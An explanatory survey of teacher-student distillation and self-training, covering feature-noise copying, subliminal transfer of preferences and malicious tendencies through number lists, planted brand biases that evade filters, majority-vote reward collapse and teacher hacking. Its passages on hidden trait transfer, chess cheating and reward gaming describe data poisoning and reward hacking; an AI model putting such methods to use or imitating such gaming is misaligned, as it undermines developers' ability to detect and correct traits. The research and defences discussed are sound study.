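Students trained to match a teacher's features can also copy errors unrelated to any class. In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) trained one image encoder to reproduce the features of three frozen teachers: SigLIP2, which matches pictures with text, SAM3, which outlines objects, and the large DINOv3 model. The features of such teachers contain patterns that don't correspond to anything in the picture. SigLIP2's feature maps have "holes" along their borders. The original SAM, which processes a picture in square windows, has strong artefacts at the windows' edges, and one of the smaller DINOv3 models often produces isolated patches with very large values.

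Much of this noise is a systematic error because it depends on a patch's position, which the student can represent. Ranzinger and colleagues report that, without a countermeasure, the student learns the noise in the small output network that imitates each teacher, and some of it leaks into the encoder's own features, where it would affect any probe or other model that uses them. The team therefore shifted the teachers' and student's views of each picture independently during training, so that position no longer predicted the noise. In their published examples, the DINOv3 features contain speckles that are missing from the student's imitation, but the team did not separately measure how much the shifts contributed.

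The student didn't copy every failure. SAM3's public demonstration couldn't outline people when given the query "person", but the same query worked when the student replaced SAM3's encoder. Ranzinger and colleagues think that small differences in the features moved the result across a decision threshold. Imperfect copying usually made results worse, though. On a benchmark for outlining objects named in a text query, SAM3 scored 54.1 with its own encoder and 44.7 with the larger student's. The score fell by about five points on one set of mostly natural images and by 19 points on sports equipment.

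## Can a student acquire traits that its training data do not show?

A student can also acquire a trait from training data that contain no visible sign of it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their main experiment, which Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, and several other teams have since repeated, has four steps:

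1. Give a language model an instruction such as "You love owls". This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue short lists of numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything else.
3. Train a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. This copy is the student.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student names owls more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues got the same effect when they trained the preference into the teacher instead of stating it in an instruction, and when the teacher wrote program code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues also had other language models search the teacher's output for the hidden trait, and that these models did not find it.

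Training on numbers might change a model's answers regardless of the teacher's preference, so the experiment needs a control student whose teacher was not instructed to have that preference. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, included one when they transferred a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. Before training, the model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. After training, the control student chose them in 2.9%, and the student whose teacher preferred cats chose them in 91.1%.

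Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment, here a tendency to give malicious answers, can spread in the same way. The headline of Hughes's (2026) news report on the study, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, quotes one such answer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of trait in two models. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the trait, with standard deviations for the students.

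| Trait | Qwen before | Qwen student | Llama before | Llama student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1 | 30.7 ± 15.7 | 1.0 | 17.8 ± 22.5 |
| Cat | 1.7 | 6.5 ± 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Dog | 10.3 | 28.9 ± 21.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 ± 25.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 ± 1.0 |
| Whale | 0.6 | 48.1 ± 29.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Malicious answers | 0.0 | 29.5 ± 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 ± 0.6 |

In Qwen, misalignment transferred consistently, but the animal preferences varied greatly between runs. In Llama, only the preference for owls rose noticeably. The table compares students with the untrained model rather than with control students, but Li and colleagues' control suggests that number lists alone change Qwen's answers very little. With the same model, the preference for cats reached 91.1% in one study and 6.5% in the other, so the details of training matter a lot.

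### What a shared start guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from identical weights. Suppose the teacher learned its trait in one small gradient step, which changed its weights by $d$. For squared error, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take any input. The teacher's output on it now differs from the student's by about $Jd$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights.
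2. The student takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's output. With learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J d$.
3. The inner product of the two changes shows whether they point in similar directions:

$$d^\top (\eta J^\top J d) = \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

4. A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher. It takes the student closer unless $Jd$ is zero, which means that the teacher's training left its output on this input unchanged.

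The teacher learned the trait by taking a training step that lowered a particular loss. A student step that points partly in the same direction therefore also lowers that loss, even though the student never trains on it. The argument does not require the input to be related to the trait.

For example, suppose the teacher's two weights increased by 0.3 and 0.1, and the output on some unrelated input is the first weight plus twice the second. The teacher's output has then risen by 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights increase by 0.05 and 0.10. Both weights increase, as the teacher's did, though in different proportions. If the output were instead the first weight minus three times the second, the teacher's output wouldn't have changed, so the student's weights wouldn't change either.

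The guarantee doesn't hold if the student and teacher start from different weights. The gap between their outputs then depends on the two starting points as well as on what the teacher learned, and the same weight can have different functions in the two networks. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the small DINOv3 students, which can't share their much larger teacher's starting weights. It also covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands of steps.

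### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a small MNIST network that has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten outputs. The three extra outputs are not trained directly, but they change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only the three extra outputs, using only images of random noise.

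In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 random seeds. The students classified 55.3% of real test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, although their training data contained neither digits nor the teacher's answers to them. Accuracy in individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

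In Li and colleagues' version, the student reached 75.2% accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it did not. Training only the hidden layers gave 73.1%. When the team froze the hidden layers, accuracy stayed at 8.4%, the same as with no training. So the student learns to recognize digits through the hidden layers, which serve both sets of outputs. Noise also worked better than real digit images as input. Li and colleagues think this is because noise activates a wider range of the network's features.

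Kitkana and Arora also tested whether the theorem's mechanism continues after the first step. At each step, they compared the student's update with the one that would have improved its digit classification. The two pointed in slightly similar directions at 78% of the steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. This small overlap was enough to teach the student to classify digits. When the researchers removed it from every update, accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, but the distillation loss, which measures how closely the student matches the extra outputs, was practically unchanged.

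### Different starting models

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original study. Liu and colleagues let Qwen, Llama and Gemma models teach one another and trained each student on the number lists that best fitted the trait by the student's own estimate. Students named owls in 7% to 29% of their answers when the teacher was the same model, but in about 1% to 2% when it was a different one. Malicious answers reached 45% when Qwen taught Qwen and stayed below 1% between any two different models.

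In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found weaker transfer that such tests could easily miss. They used small models from the Pythia family, most with 160 million weights, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows the median gain among only those students, so the typical gain over all students is lower.

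| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even when both the starting weights and the data order differed, more students beat every control than the roughly 2% expected by chance. A shared start is therefore not necessary, although it makes the effect much stronger. This is consistent with the theorem, in which a shared start is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability.

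Preferences pass between models more easily when the teacher writes ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that attributes this to faint traces of the preference in the text, which human readers and language models can often find.

### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank and colleagues explain the effect with a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's internal features. An instruction to love cats changes the teacher's features much as adding such a vector would. The vector makes the model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way specific to that model. A student that learns the vector to predict those numbers therefore also talks about cats.

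When the team removed the vector from the teacher's features but kept the instruction, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along the student's own learned vector removed more than half of the trait from its answers. The explanation also predicts which traits fail to transfer. For four animals, the vector had no effect on Qwen's stated preference, and the preference did not transfer through numbers either.

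Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers reflect meaningful associations, such as a cat's nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. They also found that students of instructed teachers did not learn a steering vector, which seems to contradict Blank and colleagues. The two teams may have looked for different vectors. Blank and colleagues calculated theirs from the instruction, while Hadley and Gultepe calculated theirs from requests for information about each animal.

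The order of the numbers carries more of the signal in some models than in others. Shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers greatly reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. Tang and colleagues instead drew every number at random, matching only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of its lists. These random lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animals without a teacher, by training them on uniformly random numbers and leaving selected ones out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same recipe.

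A student can acquire traits similar to its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when a student picks up its teacher's preference, its preferences for similar things, such as animals from the same group, tend to rise too.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that much more complex traits can transfer. They trained a teacher to calculate the outputs of a small random network from four input numbers. They then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on word lists and everyday answers that the teacher had written without any digits. The student's predictions of the network's outputs had an $R^2$ of 0.38, compared with 0.92 for the teacher and 0.27 for the best linear formula. When the student was trained on the teacher's words alone, $R^2$ was 0.00, although the student still learned to answer with four numbers.

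A single steering vector, optimized directly for this task, did as well as the student on ordinary inputs (0.39) but much worse on unfamiliar ones (0.11, compared with the student's 0.29), so one vector doesn't account for everything the student learned. In another test, students trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for control students.

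### Failed replications and training settings

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is a fragile by-product of one training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how many directions the weights can change in. The team found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Transfer also depended on the surrounding text. A student trained with Qwen's default instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in 12.9% when tested with no instruction. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

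Feng and colleagues dispute the main claim. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a student trained on all its weights did so 3% of the time. But training all the weights also produced the effect with far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia too. The effect is therefore not confined to LoRA, though it is much harder to produce without it. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest trait, so their figures show how strong transfer can be rather than how strong it would be in an ordinary training run.

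The failures with Llama 3.1 probably have a similar cause. After Hadley and Gultepe searched for suitable training settings, their Llama students named the teacher's animal almost every time. Feng's and Tang's teams both obtained the effect with plain gradient descent, although Blank and colleagues concluded that it requires an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

### Prevention

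Feng and colleagues found that penalizing large changes to the student's weights, an obvious defence against transfer, strengthened it instead. They suspect that such penalties favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit its numbers. Another defence, liminal training, penalizes departures from the starting model's outputs early on and then relaxes the penalty. Its developers reported success in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it reduced accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%.

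Liu and colleagues had more success by penalizing movement only along the direction of the unwanted trait. In Qwen, malicious answers fell from 29.5% to 6.4% and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, the penalty lowered accuracy by about four points in the animal tests. The method works only for traits that developers know to look for. Starting the student from a different model removed most of the effect in the same team's tests, but Tang and colleagues' results show that it isn't a complete defence.

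Checking each dataset separately can also miss hidden traits. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that adding clean examples can bring out a trait that the original data alone barely produced.

### Biases planted in a teacher

A bias deliberately planted in a teacher can spread through ordinary distillation because the teacher's answers contain it. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, studied biases such as recommending a particular brand. When the bias affected only one task, it appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's answers and 76.9% of the student's. On tasks outside the student's training, a more general bias appeared 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher.

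A student can learn a bias from biased examples even if it and its teacher started from different weights. Removing those examples would remove the source of the bias, but the automatic filters that Chaudhari and colleagues tested failed to catch them. In subliminal learning, by contrast, the student acquires the teacher's trait even after researchers have removed every example that shows it.

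## What happens when each student becomes the next teacher?

A student that makes fewer errors than its teacher can also produce better labels, so engineers can use it as the next teacher. Self-training repeats this step. The first teacher learns from a set of true labels, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The frozen teacher labels a large amount of unlabelled data.
2. The engineers keep only the confident labels, usually those where the teacher gives its top class a probability above some threshold.
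3. They train a student on these pseudo-labels, often together with the true labels.
4. They freeze the student and use it as the teacher for the next round.

Freezing the teacher fixes the targets within a round, but they change when the student becomes the next teacher. Only the true labels connect this series of models to the correct answers. If a round leaves them out, the student learns only from the previous model's answers.

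### Two rounds with 1,000 pictures

In an example with invented figures, the first teacher labels 1,000 pictures of vehicles and gets 800 right. In one version, its 200 errors are scattered over all kinds of picture. In the other, it labels 160 of the 200 pictures of garbage trucks at night as cars, and its other 40 errors are scattered. In both versions, the students learn from pseudo-labels alone, with a confidence threshold of 90%.

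| | Random errors | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher's correct labels | 800 | 800 |
| Confident labels kept | 550 | 660 |
| Wrong labels among them | 50 (9%) | 160 (24%) |
| First student's correct labels | 900 | 780 |
| Confident labels kept in round 2 | 770 | 900 |
| Wrong labels among them | 20 (3%) | 200 (22%) |
| Second student's correct labels | 950 | 790 |

When the teacher's errors are random, its confidence is usually low on the pictures it mislabels, so the threshold removes 150 of the 200 wrong labels. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of picture, as in the earlier cluster example, and each student improves on its teacher.

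With the systematic error, the teacher assigns high confidence to the label "car" for night-time trucks. The threshold keeps 150 of these wrong labels and only 10 correct labels for night-time trucks, so the first student labels all 200 as cars. It corrects half of the scattered errors but is still less accurate than its teacher. In round 2, no night-time truck has a correct label, so the second student can't learn to recognize them from the pseudo-labels. A higher threshold wouldn't help, because it would remove the scattered errors first.

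The number of confident labels rises by 40% in one column and 36% in the other. Growing confidence therefore doesn't show whether the loop is correcting errors or reinforcing them.

### Noisy Student

The best-known success of this loop is Noisy Student, developed at Google. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. The first teacher, EfficientNet-B7, learned from ImageNet's true labels. It then labelled pictures from a collection of 300 million. A larger network, EfficientNet-L2, learned from those labels and the true ones. This student reached 87.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.5% for the same network without the extra pictures. A second round raised accuracy to 88.1% and a third to 88.4%. The third round also used twice as many unlabelled pictures per training step, so its gain may not come from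 the better teacher.

The confidence threshold was only 30%. It was mainly meant to exclude pictures outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, not to find wrong labels.

The "noise" in the method's name applies to the student. The teacher labels clean pictures, while the student has to give the same answers for distorted ones, with parts of its network randomly switched off. Without noise, a student could match the teacher's soft targets by copying the teacher exactly, and the unlabelled pictures would then have nothing more to teach it. The team tested this with a smaller network, EfficientNet-B5, as both teacher and student:

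| Training | 1.3 million unlabelled pictures | 130 million |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| No distortion of unlabelled pictures | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| No noise at all on unlabelled pictures | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise in the teacher as well | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Noise accounts for most of the gain. It makes the student treat a picture and its distorted versions alike, so the teacher's isolated mistakes are harder to copy. It protects less against an error like the one with the night-time trucks, because a distorted picture of a truck at night still shows a truck at night.

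### Confirmation bias

The rounds can be much shorter. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) had a network relabel its unlabelled images after every pass through the data. They call it confirmation bias when the network fits its own wrong labels, becomes more confident in them and then becomes harder to correct.

They tried two remedies on CIFAR-10. One was to include at least 16 images with true labels in every batch of 100. With only 500 true labels in the whole dataset, a batch would otherwise contain about one such image. The other was mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so that the network learns to make less extreme predictions. The table shows error rates on validation images.

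| Method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained on only the 500 true labels, without the unlabelled images, had a test error of 43.6%. Plain self-training probably did worse, though the two tests weren't identical. During training, the network's certainty about its wrong predictions rose sharply, and the remedies reduced it. With 4,000 true labels, the first predictions were better and the remedies made much less difference.

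### When theory predicts improvement

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that a student improves on its teacher under certain conditions. They call two inputs neighbours if slightly altered versions of them overlap. The main conditions are:

- The teacher mislabels less than a third of every class.
- Any group of inputs no larger than the mislabelled share of its class has more than three times as many neighbours in that class, counting the group itself. This is called expansion.
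- Slight alterations rarely change an input's true class. The share of inputs for which they can is at most $\mu$.

The student must also minimize a loss that penalizes disagreement with the pseudo-labels and different answers for altered versions of the same input. Suppose the teacher mislabels 10 of the 40 pictures in a neighbourhood and labels the other 30 correctly. A student that gives neighbours the same label can copy the 10 mistakes only by disagreeing with the teacher on the other 30, so correcting the mistakes gives the lower loss.

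Let $c$ be the expansion factor or one divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any class, whichever is smaller. The result is then

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{teacher's error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

With $c = 5$ and $\mu = 0.1\%$, a teacher with a 20% error produces a student with an error of at most 10.25%. If the conditions still hold, the next round lowers this bound to about 5.4%, and further rounds bring it towards 0.5%.

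In the systematic version of the truck example, the conditions can fail in the first round. If the 1,000 pictures include 400 garbage trucks, the teacher mislabels at least 40% of that class. So 80% overall accuracy doesn't guarantee improvement.

### Majority votes as rewards

One form of self-training for language models uses reinforcement learning, with the model's own most common answer in place of the true one. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 64 times. They took the most frequent answer as the label, gave matching answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and updated the model to make rewarded answers more likely. The updated model's answers then determined the next labels, so the teacher changed at every step.

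The training problems came from the test itself, without their solutions. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to the result of training on the true answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. On the mathematics tests, the trained model's single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the loop did more than teach the model to repeat its original majority answers.

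At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers used as labels were correct, but Zuo and colleagues calculated that 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

That 92% overstates how useful the rewards were. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem whose solution is 5: three 7s, one 5, and six other numbers that each occur once. The majority label is 7. The six other numbers correctly receive 0, so 60% of the rewards are right, but training reinforces only the incorrect answer 7.

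Some of the early improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. This small gap suggests that many of its failures had a cause other than the mathematics, such as rambling or an unreadable final answer. After training, it solved 71.2% and 39.2%, and its answers to the easiest problems were 73% shorter. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on other tests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests an explanation that depends on whether the reward errors across a whole batch have a component in common. Errors without one would tend to cancel, like the scattered mistakes in the truck example.

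### From early gains to collapse

Longer training on more problems can reverse these gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two training sets, the model roughly matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at three quarters of the level reached with true answers, and then collapsed. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earns the maximum reward because every vote is unanimous. This collapse of answers differs from the collapse of features in an encoder.

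He et al. tested five ways for a model to reward itself, including majority votes and several measures of confidence. All of them raised accuracy at first and later lowered it, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, while rewarding low average uncertainty made the text repetitive.

Their theory explains why errors grow. Suppose the majority answer has probability $p$. If the model fully optimized its reward in each round, subject to a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the previous model, the odds of that answer would change to

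$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Real training moves only part of the way in each step, but in the same direction. If the odds of a wrong answer double each round, its probability rises from 40% to 57%, 73% and then 84%, while the probability of a correct answer that starts at 30% falls to 21%, 14% and then 8%. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a correct majority grows in the same way. *Co-RL* (2026) proves a similar result for problems with two possible answers: an even split is unstable, and training reinforces whichever answer is ahead. It proposes taking the labels from a different model.

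Some warning signs can be measured only with true answers, such as the falling share of correct rewards that He and colleagues found while the self-assigned reward kept rising. Signs that can be measured without true answers are ambiguous or late. Shafayat and colleagues saw the self-assigned reward and the model's KL divergence from its starting version jump suddenly, but at about the same time as accuracy dropped. A high reward isn't a reliable warning either, because in a run with only 32 problems it approached its maximum without a collapse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors each problem separately, recording the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the leading answer has recently changed.

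Shafayat and colleagues also tried a frozen teacher. They took a majority vote over the original model's answers to each problem once, stored the results, and used them as labels throughout training. Training became much more stable, and the student was about as accurate as one trained on changing labels. The stored labels contain the original model's mistakes but can't pick up the student's later ones.

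### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues found that a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained for 600 steps with majority-vote rewards, remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. This is the opposite of most machine learning, where more data make training safer.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model of $N$ problems that each have two possible answers. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of the first answer to problem $i$, and let $F(z_i)$ be the average push it receives from its own votes. The log-odds then change at the rate

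$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term comes from weights that affect only one problem, which get a share $1/N$ of the training. The second comes from weights that move every answer in the same direction, such as a general preference for a certain number, and $\lambda$ measures their influence. With few problems, each answer settles quickly and the shared preference has little time to grow. With many, the answers stay undecided for longer, and a small chance imbalance can grow until it decides them all.

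With three votes per problem, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. The largest value of $F$ is $F^* \approx 0.096$. In Ding's simulations, where half the problems initially favoured each answer, collapse began at about

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F_{\text{start}})}$$

Here $F_{\text{start}}$ is the size of the push at the beginning. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the limit is about 370 problems if the favoured answers start at a probability of 60%, and about 1,900 if they start at 70%. Above 79%, the model predicts no collapse for any number of problems. This agrees with He and colleagues' observation that models less certain at the start collapsed sooner.

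Ding also trained a small transformer with majority-vote rewards. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory is weaker as a forecast, because predictions based on the untrained network could rank runs by risk but were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

### Models trained on their own output

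Generative models can form a similar chain, in which each model learns from the previous model's text or images as if they were real data. Shumailov and colleagues studied this in an influential 2024 paper. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), the models gradually lose information about the real data, a failure known as model collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the extreme case, total collapse, as the point at which a language model produces only one token.

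Limited samples are enough to reduce diversity over successive generations, even without a vote or reward. Suppose each model learns only how often each word occurs in 100 words written by its predecessor. A word with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not occurring at all. If it doesn't occur, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. On average, the chance that two randomly drawn words differ shrinks by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it has fallen to about 37% of its original value.

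In a chain of generative models, each model starts with the errors of the previous one and adds its own. Random errors are therefore harmful in such a chain, although a classifier can average them out.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that this result depends on throwing away the old data. In its analysis, error grows with every generation when new synthetic data replace the old data, but levels off when the new data are added to a collection that includes the original real data.

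A simple case shows why. Suppose each model estimates an average from a batch of data and then generates the next batch around its estimate, and each batch adds a random error with variance $v$. If every batch replaces the last, the total variance after $n$ batches is $nv$. If the models keep all the batches, the newest one is only $1/n$ of the data, so its error counts $1/n^2$ as much:

$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,v$$

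After ten batches, the variance is $10v$ with replacement and $1.55v$ with accumulation. Ten batches of real data would give $0.1v$, so accumulation keeps the error from growing without limit but is still much worse than real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* makes the same point about actual models.

Accumulation gives less protection against a systematic error. If each synthetic batch is also shifted by an amount $b$ in the same direction, the shift after ten batches is $9b$ with replacement and $1.9b$ with accumulation. The shift with accumulation is $b(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \dots)$, which grows more slowly but has no upper limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that biased estimates speed up collapse, and cites work in which fresh real data in every round prevented it. In the simple case where each batch replaces the last, the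 shift never exceeds $b$ if fresh real data make up half of every batch, but it can approach $9b$ if they make up only a tenth.

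## When does agreement with the teacher rise while correctness falls?

A frozen teacher can't learn its student's mistakes, but the student can still become less accurate as its outputs move closer to the teacher's. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) calls this teacher hacking. The name comes from reward hacking, in which a model raises an imperfect score without getting better at the task. For example, a model scored by majority vote over its own answers can get unanimous votes by giving every problem the same answer.

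For example, suppose the correct answer is 0 on a number line and the teacher's answer is 3. If the student's answer moves from 1 to 4.5, its distance from the teacher's answer shrinks from 2 to 1.5, but its distance from the correct answer grows from 1 to 4.5.

### An experiment with a known truth

A request to summarize an article has many good answers, so measuring how far a language model is from the truth is hard. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore used a third model, which they called the oracle, as the truth. This was Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion weights. In the main experiment, the teacher had 800 million weights and the student had 250 million.

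The prompts came from three real datasets: news articles to summarize (XSum), English sentences to translate into German, and a mixed set of written instructions. In the first stage of training, the oracle answered 25,000 to 100,000 prompts, depending on the dataset, and both the teacher and the student learned from its answers. In the second stage, the student learned from the teacher alone, training on 200,000 to 500,000 prompts to match the teacher's probabilities for every token (a word or piece of a word).

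To compare two models $a$ and $b$, the team used the distance

$$D(a, b) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim a} \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(a(\cdot \mid y_{<i}) \,\|\, b(\cdot \mid y_{<i})\big)$$

Here model $a$ writes an answer $y$, and the sum is of the KL divergences between the two models' predictions for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Teacher hacking occurs when $D(\text{teacher}, \text{student})$ falls during training while $D(\text{oracle}, \text{student})$ rises. The team measured both on held-out prompts.

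In the basic experiment, the teacher answered every prompt once, and the student made 50 passes through these stored answers. The student's distance to the teacher kept falling, but its distance to the oracle fell at first and then rose, so a plot of one against the other is U-shaped. The distance to the oracle also rose in translation and instruction following, and with two other loss functions, but it remained stable during the first one to three passes.

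The team then changed where the training answers came from. The table shows the results for summarization.

| Training answers | Student's distance to the oracle |
|---|---|
| One stored teacher answer per prompt | Falls, then rises |
| As many stored answers, but for only half or a fifth of the prompts | Higher |
| Two or three stored teacher answers per prompt | Lower |
| 90% stored, 10% newly written by the student | Levels off |
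| Half stored, half newly written by the student | No hacking |
| All newly written by the teacher | Keeps falling |
| All newly written by the student | Keeps falling |

The rise came from repeatedly using a limited sample of the teacher's answers. If the teacher's errors alone had caused it, students given new answers at every pass would also have moved away from the oracle, because they got closer to the teacher than the student with stored answers did. Instead, they moved closer to the oracle. More varied prompts reduced the problem but made almost no difference in translation, perhaps because the sentences were short and similar.

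Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which a student also gets worse at matching the teacher on new prompts. In practice, the difference between the two is small. When they trained a 77-million-weight student with an 800-million-weight teacher, the student's distance from the teacher rose slightly on new prompts, which they classify as overfitting. With a 250-million-weight teacher, the distance stayed flat, which they classify as hacking.

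They also propose a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. When training used new answers at every pass, the distance to the teacher followed a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For example, if the distance is 8 after one pass and 4 after four, it should be 2 after 16. A distance of 3 would depart from the power law, and in the experiments such departures coincided with hacking.

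You can't tell from the sign how much harm has occurred. When the team reduced the variety of prompts, the distance to the teacher hardly changed, but the distance to the oracle increased. An engineer who could see only the distance to the teacher would have missed this.

### On-policy distillation

Training on answers that the student has just written is called on-policy distillation. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model that chooses actions.) Each training step works as follows:

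1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The frozen teacher reads the same prompt and answer. At every position, it computes how probable the student's next token was, given everything before it.
3. If the student gave a token probability $q$ and the teacher gave it $p$, the token's score is $\ln(p/q)$.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

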